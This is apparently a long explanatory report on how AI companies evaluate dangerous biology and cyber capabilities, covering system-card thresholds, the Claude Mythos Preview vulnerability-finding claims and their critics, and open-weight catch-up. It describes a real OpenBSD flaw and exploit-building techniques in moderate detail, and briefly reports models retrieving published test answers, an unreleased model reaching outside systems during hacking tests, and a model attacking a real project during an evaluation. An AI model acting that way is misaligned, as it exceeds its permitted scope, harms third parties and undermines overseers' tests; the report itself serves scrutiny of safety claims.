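| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on some |

Opus 4 scored within the acceptable range in the planning trial but above the rule-in threshold on one virology task. "Cannot rule it out" is a fair, perhaps generous, description of these mixed results.

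Anthropic's decision to clear Sonnet 4 may well have been correct, but the published results do not establish that it was. Anthropic set out to rule out the danger for this model, yet Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, which by Anthropic's own rules called for more evaluation. The company noted that the model was below the rule-in line, but clearing it required a score below the rule-out line. Anthropic did have other evidence. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte found Sonnet 4 about as helpful as its predecessor, and people who used it in the planning trial gained less than those with Opus 4. However, Anthropic ran that trial with an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that it considered "likely less capable".

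### Checking the critics against the cards

The best-known criticism of such reports, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), appeared within weeks. In it, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish strong-looking results and then call their models safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion. The Anthropic and OpenAI cards support most of his argument, but they don't support two of its details.

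Stein-Perlman first complains that companies do not explain their thresholds, and calls two of Anthropic's absurd. One comes from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. To reach Anthropic's threshold for "significant additional risk", people with the model had to score five times as high, which is 125%, or achieve a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points, they would have needed 105%. On that reading, no model could have reached the threshold against this comparison group, however dangerous it was.

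The lower line had a different problem, because the trial was too small to distinguish the measured ratio of 2.53 from the line's 2.8. The line corresponds to a score of 70%. The people with Opus 4 scored 63%, and the margin was 13 points either way for both them and the comparison group. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, though both groups' scores are unlikely to be that far off together. Anthropic seems to have recognised this uncertainty, since it treated a result on the acceptable side of the line as too close to clear the model.

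The other threshold concerns the 33 questions about biological weapons. Both models beat the experts on 17 of them, so they were already roughly at expert level. Anthropic set the threshold at 27, although the danger it was assessing was that a model could help people with basic training. Anthropic added that human grading made this test unreliable.

A second complaint is that readers cannot tell which tests decided the matter. This is true of Anthropic's biology section, which gives a threshold for most tests but no rule for combining the results. Both models scored above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, but Anthropic set that result aside because the test had saturated, with even the previous model beating the experts. Setting aside an uninformative test is reasonable, but it means that one of the tests meant to clear a model can no longer do so. Anthropic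 also wrote that it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. The card does not explain how that probabilistic model connects the scores to the risk.

Stein-Perlman makes a similar point about OpenAI's o3. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not state what result would show they had crossed that threshold. The post also claims, too strongly, that o3 matched or substantially outperformed experts on three of the four biology tests. On a test of fixing faulty laboratory protocols, every version of o3 scored below the experts' consensus score of 54%, and only a version with browsing and no safety training reached the median expert's 42%. On a test of tacit knowledge, o3 beat the 80th-percentile score among PhD-level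 experts (63%) but not their consensus score (80%). Whether o3 beat the experts therefore depends on which expert score is used, and OpenAI did not say which comparison mattered.

The post reports that Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro on biology because the model did not "consistently or completely" help with the main bottlenecks, and that the company published results from six multiple-choice tests without human scores. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the model was weaker than an expert or whether Google considered it safe despite being stronger.

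The complaint that people repeat most often is about cyber capabilities. OpenAI said that neither o3 nor the smaller o4-mini could "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, but according to the post, OpenAI's Deep Research, a research agent built on an early version of o3, had solved 70% of them without using the internet. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* attributes the 70% to the released version with internet access. Without it, that version solved 47%. OpenAI also tested an unreleased version, with settings adjusted to improve its offline performance, and the post may be referring to that one.

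Many of the challenges had published solutions, and OpenAI found runs in which Deep Research retrieved them. When OpenAI removed those runs, the success rate on a single attempt fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, which was within the margin of error of the offline rate. The 70% figure counts success within twelve attempts, so it overstates hacking skill. o3 itself solved 59% within twelve attempts without browsing.

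Even with the number corrected, OpenAI's report is flawed because it does not give the threshold for High risk that the company compared these scores with. OpenAI said that even 70% fell short, but a reader told that 59% is not enough cannot know whether 75% would be. OpenAI sensibly discounted the challenges because each has one clear goal and a known flaw to find, while a real attack requires a chain of steps against defenders. It also had stronger evidence on o3. The model could not complete OpenAI's simulated network attacks unless the testers gave it the code for the solution, and an outside firm, Pattern Labs, found that it solved none of four hard challenges. OpenAI would have made a better case by basing its conclusion on those results and stating what success on the simulated networks would have meant.

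Anthropic's cyber section was weaker still. The company had no formal cyber threshold. Its main indicators of catastrophic risk were challenges that involved attacking networks of several machines. Opus 4 solved two of the four, and Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. The card reports no scores for three larger simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, which Anthropic called its most realistic test, only that Opus 4 did "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7. According to Stein-Perlman, Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of those three. Anthropic did not run Sonnet 4 on them. It still concluded that neither Opus 4 nor Sonnet 4 had catastrophically risky cyber abilities.

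The post's last main charge is poor elicitation. In Anthropic's tests on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. If they are roughly comparable, the tester's method made ten times as much difference to the score as the change of model.

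The number of attempts matters in a similar way. Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on an AI research test when the model had one attempt, then about 0.72 after recalculating for several. For a task with a 15% chance of success per attempt, eight independent attempts give

1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 73%

as the chance of at least one success. Neither way of counting is wrong. Several attempts are the better measure when an attacker can cheaply see which one worked, as with much hacking, and one attempt is better when a wrong answer looks like a right one. Anthropic followed this reasoning on a set of creative biology questions, where it preferred Opus 4's average score of 0.45 to its best-of-30 score of 0.81, because a hypothetical attacker couldn't tell which answers were correct.

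No company replied in the discussion under the post. One commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that tests leave out abilities that real work needs, such as long-term memory, so a good score exaggerates a model's usefulness. That is a reasonable argument, but the same commenter could not see why it would lead Anthropic to treat one of the two Claude 4 models as possibly dangerous and clear the other.

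### Reasons to play danger down

Most of the errors in these reports make models look less dangerous than they are, the opposite of what people who suspect AI companies of hype would expect. Testing an early version of a model, giving it weak tools or allowing it only one attempt lowers its score. Setting a danger threshold that no model can cross, or not publishing the pass mark, makes it easier to call a high score acceptable.

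The companies' own rules help explain this. When OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025, its rules allowed it to deploy only models whose risk it rated "medium" or below after safeguards. It rated Deep Research medium, and a rating one step higher would have blocked the release. Two months later, new rules allowed OpenAI to release a model rated "high" if it had sufficient safeguards, but safeguards take time to build and can annoy customers. Anthropic's ASL-3 filters, for example, used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

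A company also has reasons to exaggerate. Saying that a model might help someone make a weapon makes the model sound powerful, and restraining it makes the company sound responsible. Kaplan's remarks to TIME gave both impressions, whatever the motive. Whether the incentive to exaggerate or to downplay danger is stronger probably depends on the timing and on what the company would have to do after finding a danger. Anthropic had already built the safeguards when it said it could not clear Opus 4, so the admission did not stop the release. OpenAI would have had to hold back Deep Research if it had reached a similar verdict. This suggests that companies will be franker about a danger once they can sell the model anyway.

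A company can underestimate what its model can do on a test and still overestimate how much that ability matters. Anthropic itself pointed out that a written plan is a weak stand-in for a weapon, and every participant in its trial made at least one error that would have been critical. Opus 4 was also among the models in the later Active Site trial, where access to models gave novices no detectable advantage in completing laboratory work.

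### What the newer reports do better

Companies now sometimes say that a model *has* crossed a threshold, which is the clearest improvement in their reporting. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, puts the Astra model at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model OpenAI has placed there. The paper says this means that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Other people can test that claim, which they could not do with "sufficiently succeed". Anthropic's September 2026 cards likewise placed a model between two named levels, whereas the Opus 4 card had said only that the company could not rule out that the model had reached one.

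Outsiders can't always check whether a company followed its testing rules, even when the rules are clear. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* says a new model needs the full set of danger tests if it represents at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training that also counts better methods) or if six months of improvements have accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic ran only a voluntary set of automated tests. Readers can't check the first condition because only Anthropic can measure the model's effective compute.

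Scores are still hard to compare between reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI's results on hacking challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. But o3 had solved 59% of the professional-level challenges that April. GPT-5 was surely not that much worse at hacking than o3, its predecessor, so OpenAI must have changed the challenges or the way it ran them. OpenAI also began rewriting its rulebook in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal hacking tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

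Google shows less sign of progress. Its policy defines the biology threshold by "additional expected harm at severe scale", a phrase that doesn't specify which test result would show it. Google leads none of the six categories in *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Anthropic leads five, and OpenAI leads the sixth, risk assessment, because of its broader set of tests and more varied outside testing.

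**Outside testers.** The o3 card included findings from three outside groups, including METR's warning that testing a finished model allows only limited assurances. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic named the British and American government institutes as testers but did not publish their findings. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a further step, in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement has protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results, but its value will depend on whether an assessor can publish a conclusion that OpenAI dislikes. The assessors cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so their work may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold for biology or hacking.

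OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for success on a single attempt and acknowledges that they can be too narrow. Its method resamples the model's attempts at each problem but treats the set of problems as fixed. Suppose a model always solves ten of twenty challenges and always fails the other ten. The method would give a success rate of 50% with no uncertainty, but a different twenty challenges of the same kind might easily have produced seven successes or thirteen. If the challenges are a random sample of such problems, an ordinary calculation gives a margin of about 22 percentage points either way. This wider margin is the relevant one for readers who want to know how well the model hacks in general, rather than on those twenty challenges.

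A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. A safety case starts with the verdict and sets out everything that must be true for it to hold, whereas a system card lists results and then gives a verdict. For Sonnet 4, the verdict might have been that the model could not significantly help a person with basic training make a weapon. It would have rested on narrower claims: that nobody can make a weapon without a particular step, that Sonnet 4 cannot help with that step, and that the testers tried as hard as an attacker would. The two middling virology scores would then have counted against one of these claims, and Anthropic would have had to address them.

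OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, described safety cases as something the company was working towards and acknowledged how hard it will be to match the rigour of aviation when each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Two months later, *Managing frontier AI risk* said that OpenAI had introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. Safety cases are a real advance on a list of scores, but they are still written by the company that wants to proceed. They protect the public only if someone with no stake in proceeding can read and reject them.

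When TIME covered the Opus 4 release, a company that broke its own safety policy faced no outside penalty beyond damage to its reputation. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The European Union's code of practice calls for signatories to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. The passages METR quotes from the two documents don't require a company to publish the test score that would change its assessment.

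### What a reader needs in order to check a conclusion

A company could supply most of what was missing from the 2025 cards in a few pages. To check a verdict, a reader needs:

- The threat model and the exact threshold, with the baseline for comparison and any changes since the last report.
- The tests that decided the verdict, and the result on each that would have reversed it. The company should fix these before it sees the scores, and confirm that a dangerous model could actually reach them.
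- The reasoning that leads from those results to a level of risk in the world, including how the company weighs results that conflict.
- Human scores on the same tasks, with the people's training, their time limit and the tools they could use.
- The version of the model tested, whether its safeguards were on, its tools, its computing budget and number of attempts, and whether its score was still rising when the test stopped.
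- The number of problems or participants, a margin of error that reflects it, and any sign that the model found the answers online or recognised that it was in a test.
- The outside testers' own conclusions, including disagreements, with an account of who paid them and what access they had.

Some test details are dangerous to publish. Anthropic withheld certain biology thresholds and results as sensitive but showed its complete assessment to outside testing partners. That is a reasonable compromise if the partners can say publicly whether the withheld results support Anthropic's conclusion. Companies have less justification for withholding the pass mark on hacking puzzles that anyone can download.

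## Claude Mythos Preview, withheld as too dangerous

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public because it judged the model too good at breaking into software. The company said it had seen this dangerous capability at work, and it gave up general sales of its best model. A year earlier, it had said only that it had not ruled out a danger from Claude Opus 4, and it sold that model with extra filters.

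### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), makes claims about two skills, finding vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an attacker could use) and building exploits (working attacks that use those flaws). An attacker needs both, and a model can be much better at one than at the other. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, was good at finding flaws but almost never exploited them on its own.

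Anthropic said that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to test for them, and wrote a report with a demonstration. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most promising. Another copy then checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

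The oldest flaw was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver reports which stretches of numbered bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked the end of each reported stretch but not the start, so an attacker could report a start about two billion positions away from the real data. OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting one from the other, and at that distance the result was too large to store correctly and came out with the wrong sign. The false start therefore appeared to be both before the gap and after the last received byte. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed.

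Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it this way. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

The claims about exploits were more alarming. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also found and exploited a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that gives a stranger complete control of a machine over the network. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for attacks of this kind in the evening and had a working one by morning.

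Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' programs apart, but could not build a working exploit for it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to exploit.

Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for these skills. They came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every leading AI company is pursuing, so Anthropic expected other models to acquire them soon. To give defenders a head start, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million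 in cash to open-source security groups. The credits are free use of Anthropic's own product, so they presumably cost the company less than their face value.

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the model's skill at building exploits had been one of the main reasons for restricting it. They had been most worried that it could turn flaws into the components of an attack and then join those components into a complete one. The best-known objections to the announcement, however, concern the model's skill at finding flaws.

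### Error rates and human checking

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had published no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. A false positive is a report of a flaw that doesn't exist, and someone has to spend time checking it. Khlaaf also argued that withholding the model "obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*.

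The complaint was fair in April. The closest thing to an error rate came from outside contractors who checked 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Those reports were not a fair sample of everything the model had flagged, because they had already passed the model's own filter and Anthropic sent the most severe ones to people first.

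Anthropic had a good reason to publish few details, since more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers. It published cryptographic hashes for some of them. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, so if Anthropic later releases a document with the same hash, readers will know the company already had it in April. This prevents Anthropic from inventing those discoveries afterwards, but it doesn't help anyone judge the thousands of findings without a hash.

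Anthropic later published better figures in an update. The model had reported 23,019 findings and had itself rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. People had checked 1,752, and 90.6% of those were real, or about 1,590 confirmed flaws. The blogger Davi Ottenheimer, a critic of the project, objects that the 23,019 figure counts the model's output before human review, and that the reassuring 90.6% exists only because humans did the checking.

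Both points are correct, and they matter to anyone who expects the model to secure software by itself. But a busy maintainer could tolerate reports that are right nine times in ten. The unchecked findings may well include a higher share of false reports, particularly if Anthropic again checked the most serious-looking ones first.

On Khlaaf's other request, Anthropic had offered mostly anecdotes. For example, automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. That case is striking, but Anthropic chose it. Within a month, somebody ran a fairer comparison by giving Mythos Preview code that other tools had already searched thoroughly.

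### One flaw in curl

curl is a program for transferring data that runs in almost every phone, car and television. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, but the access never arrived. Someone who did have it scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code instead and sent him a report in early May.

The report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives that described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the team classed the fifth as an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI's count of four false positives is slightly off.) The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, and almost all of those were real.

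Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". He could compare it with several other AI tools that curl's developers had already used, including AISLE's and OpenAI's. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, probably including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find.

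Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. Stenberg's later figures cast doubt on this. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), written a few weeks after the scan, he reports twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting the next release, with about half of the release cycle left. Mythos Preview had found one of them. Outside researchers, many of them using AI, were sending curl more than one security report a day. Unless most of the other eleven vulnerabilities had been reported before the scan, Mythos Preview missed some of them.

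This makes the result less impressive, but also less informative about the model's limits. Anthropic ran its system about a thousand times on OpenBSD, whereas Stenberg describes a single initial scan of curl by a third party. That scan is good evidence that one pass with Mythos Preview was not much better than other AI tools at finding flaws in well-tested code. It covered only source code analysis, so it is no evidence about exploits.

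Stenberg says AI tools in general are significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser, and he expects any project that has not yet used an AI tool to discover a huge number of problems.

### AISLE's test with small models

If other tools could find such flaws too, perhaps nobody needed Mythos Preview to find them. Stanislav Fort tested this idea in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, days after the announcement. He works at AISLE, a start-up with its own AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Fort gave small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

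The models had a much easier task than Mythos Preview. Fort gave them only the function that contained the flaw and told them that a particular length value in it came from the network, which hinted at the problem. He acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that small models can find and exploit such a flaw from start to finish.

However, isolating the code is a smaller advantage than it may seem. A company could run a cheap model on each function in a program separately, and Anthropic also divided its search by file. Whether the company's approach would work depends on how often the model reports problems in functions that have none.

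A reader on X, Chase Brower, tried one of the models on the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran both versions three times on six of the models and published the results:

| Model | Flawed code: runs reporting a flaw | Repaired code: runs wrongly reporting a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
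| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The last three models called the code vulnerable whether or not it contained the flaw, so their perfect score on the flawed code is not evidence that they can recognise the flaw. Only GPT-OSS-120b told the two versions apart in every run.

Because most code is sound, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false reports than real ones. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model catches all ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only ten of its roughly 510 reports are real. The small models were wrong about the repaired function in 12 of 18 runs. Ordinary code is probably easier to recognize as sound than a function that closely resembles a flawed one, but the false-alarm rate would have to be far below 5% for the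 reports to be much use without further checking.

A good system can do that checking, and Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also has better evidence than the small-model test. Since mid-2025, it had been finding real vulnerabilities with models that anyone could buy, including all twelve of the flaws published in one security release of OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on. AISLE found these vulnerabilities by searching whole codebases, without being told which function to examine, and the maintainers accepted its findings.

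The small models did worse on harder problems. Only GPT-OSS-120b reconstructed the whole chain of reasoning behind the OpenBSD crash. Qwen3 32B had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

The small models also did not produce Mythos Preview's exploit. The FreeBSD flaw leaves an attacker room for about 304 bytes of instructions, but the attack Mythos Preview had designed needed more than 1,000, so it split the attack across 15 network requests. None of the small models proposed this when Fort described the difficulty to them. Several suggested shorter attacks that might avoid it, but nobody tested them. Fort himself suggests that this kind of inventive engineering sets a model like Mythos Preview apart.

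### How good the model is at attacking

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, questioned the exploits in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He pointed out that Anthropic had switched off sandboxing in its test. A sandbox keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer, so an attacker who takes over a browser's JavaScript engine must still escape it. The objection therefore reduces what the 181 Firefox exploits show. Carlini and colleagues do report one browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandboxes as well, so the model could sometimes do the harder job, though it is less clear how often.

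Marcus also called the model only incrementally better than its predecessors. That claim can be checked against UK AISI's tests, which Anthropic did not run. Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level exercises. It also took over the mock corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. On average it completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

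Later models finished more reliably. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and UK AISI jointly reported that the best closed models completed the attack in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. They do not name the models, but the one that succeeded 6 times was probably a later version of Mythos Preview, which had also completed UK AISI's industrial simulation.

None of these attempts faced an active defender, so they don't show how the models would fare against a well-defended company. UK AISI has since built harder networks, and newer models have beaten those too. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never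 succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. But Zero Energy had no security team watching it either, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

Epoch AI tried to measure Mythos Preview's advance by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index. Most of the benchmarks test exploit-building. Scores on the index had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored what the line would have predicted for a model released about seven months later, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

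The comparison with GPT-5.5 had been the sceptics' best argument, and Epoch AI explains why the two models had looked equal. Some early results came from an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Other comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer, harder tests separated them. One, ExploitBench, contains 41 real flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser and gives credit for each stage on the way to full control.

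Some of the index's scores come from the AI companies themselves, and one of the benchmarks behind Mythos Preview's lead is Anthropic's own. The two intervals also overlap a little. But UK AISI's network attack and ExploitBench, both built outside Anthropic, contributed to the lead too. Even at the bottom of the interval, Mythos Preview is so far ahead of the trend in exploit-building that "incrementally better" is hard to defend.

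### The surge in recorded vulnerabilities

Epoch AI had no equally good benchmark for finding flaws, so it counted the vulnerabilities that companies disclosed. Serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May.

The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, but so did a large increase in spending. If an older model found one serious flaw for every $10,000 of computing, a company that raised its budget from $1 million to $3.6 million would find about 3.6 times as many flaws with the same model, at least until the easy ones ran out. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, and an OpenAI programme called Daybreak added more. The announcement presumably also led many engineers to spend that spring looking for flaws, and the count of disclosures is not enough to separate these causes.

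An experiment could separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more spending by giving an old model and a new one the same code and the same budget. Anthropic's own tests come fairly close. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and recorded the crashes it caused. At the two mildest levels of severity, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Each model had the same number of runs, so extra runs cannot explain the difference. But Mythos Preview costs more to use, so an equal budget would have bought Opus 4.6 more attempts. Many of the crashes were also probably harmless. The test suggests that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws, perhaps twice as productive per run, but it doesn't establish how much a defender gains per dollar.

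Companies that used the model generally praised it. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, compared it with elite security researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the latest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI does not treat these companies as neutral because they were Anthropic's partners and had free credits.

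Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it reports fewer false positives and judges severity better. Its skill at building exploits probably helps, because a working attack proves that a suspected flaw is real. The small models in AISLE's test had no means of proving flaws like this, since Fort didn't give them a way to run the code, so the tools matter as well as the model.

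The surge in disclosures continued into the autumn. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerabilities in late October that people named "Black October". Disclosures are an ambiguous sign of danger because they include flaws that defenders found and fixed. But they do burden the people who make the repairs. Stenberg wrote that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours.

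### Which claims stood up

Anthropic's claim that the model was a leap in building exploits held up, and that was the skill that had worried the company most. Its claim of thousands of serious new vulnerabilities is plausible, but at the last count people had confirmed about 1,590 flaws of any severity. Nobody has shown that the model was also a leap in finding flaws, since other AI systems were already good at that and no comparison at equal cost has been published. AISLE and Stenberg were right to reject the idea that defenders had to wait for a restricted model.

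Anthropic also predicted that such capabilities would soon spread beyond companies committed to using them safely. How soon they spread is a test of its decision to withhold the model, because a head start is useful only if others catch up after some delay.

### Who can use these models now

Anthropic has widened access in stages. It first added more partners, many of which make software that other people rely on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a modestly stronger successor. A month later, that model attacked a real software project during a UK AISI test.

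Since October 6, 2026, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for one of three levels of access. Each includes Claude Mythos 5.1 and the company's other leading models, with fewer filters that block hacking requests. The original Glasswing members move to the "Specialized Access" level. Everyone else can use Claude Fable, the same model with stronger safeguards, so Anthropic now withholds only the less restricted version.

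That arrangement works only while the company controls the model. The makers of open-weight models cannot check who is using them or take them back. The UK AI Security Institute measures how far these models trail closed ones by finding the older closed model that each one equals and counting the months between their releases. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, equalled February's Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and the previous November's Opus 4.5 on simulated networks.

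Those comparisons used models from before Mythos Preview, so they did not show whether open-weight models would match its jump in capability. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released later in July, matched only part of that jump. CAISI reported that it finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, it did not reach the final stage, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security testing company Irregular, also attributes the remaining gap less to knowledge of hacking than to the ability to keep a long operation going through setbacks.

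The next version closed much of the gap. On December 8, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model had matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks with stronger security than the one from April. Kimi finished one of them in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts each are too few to rank the models or rule out a fairly large difference between them. Neither model completed Zero Energy, which the newest OpenAI models had completed, so the best closed models were still ahead.

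Moonshot said it had tried to limit the danger by cutting hacking data before releasing the model's files (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model nevertheless refused none of UK AISI's tasks. The cut may have weakened the model, but it still did at least as well as Mythos 5 on those networks.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in cyber capability depend on the test. UK AISI says its estimate of 4 to 7 months has broadly held. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gets 6 to 7 months from Epoch AI's index and ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Both estimates fit the timing of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released as an open-weight model in November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Since then, anyone with enough computing power has been able to run a model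 that attacks simulated networks about as well as Mythos Preview. It is less certain that K3.1 Pro can build exploits as well, because Kimi K3 was far behind on ExploitBench in July.

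## Attacks in which criminals and states used AI

Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro demonstrated their hacking skills in tests on simulated networks. Real attacks show what people have done with such models, although outsiders usually learn much less about an attack than about a test. The best-known case became public in November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes spying by GTG-1002, the company's name for a group it believes works for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. It noticed the campaign in mid-September, spent ten days tracing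 it, closed the group's accounts, and alerted affected organisations and the authorities.

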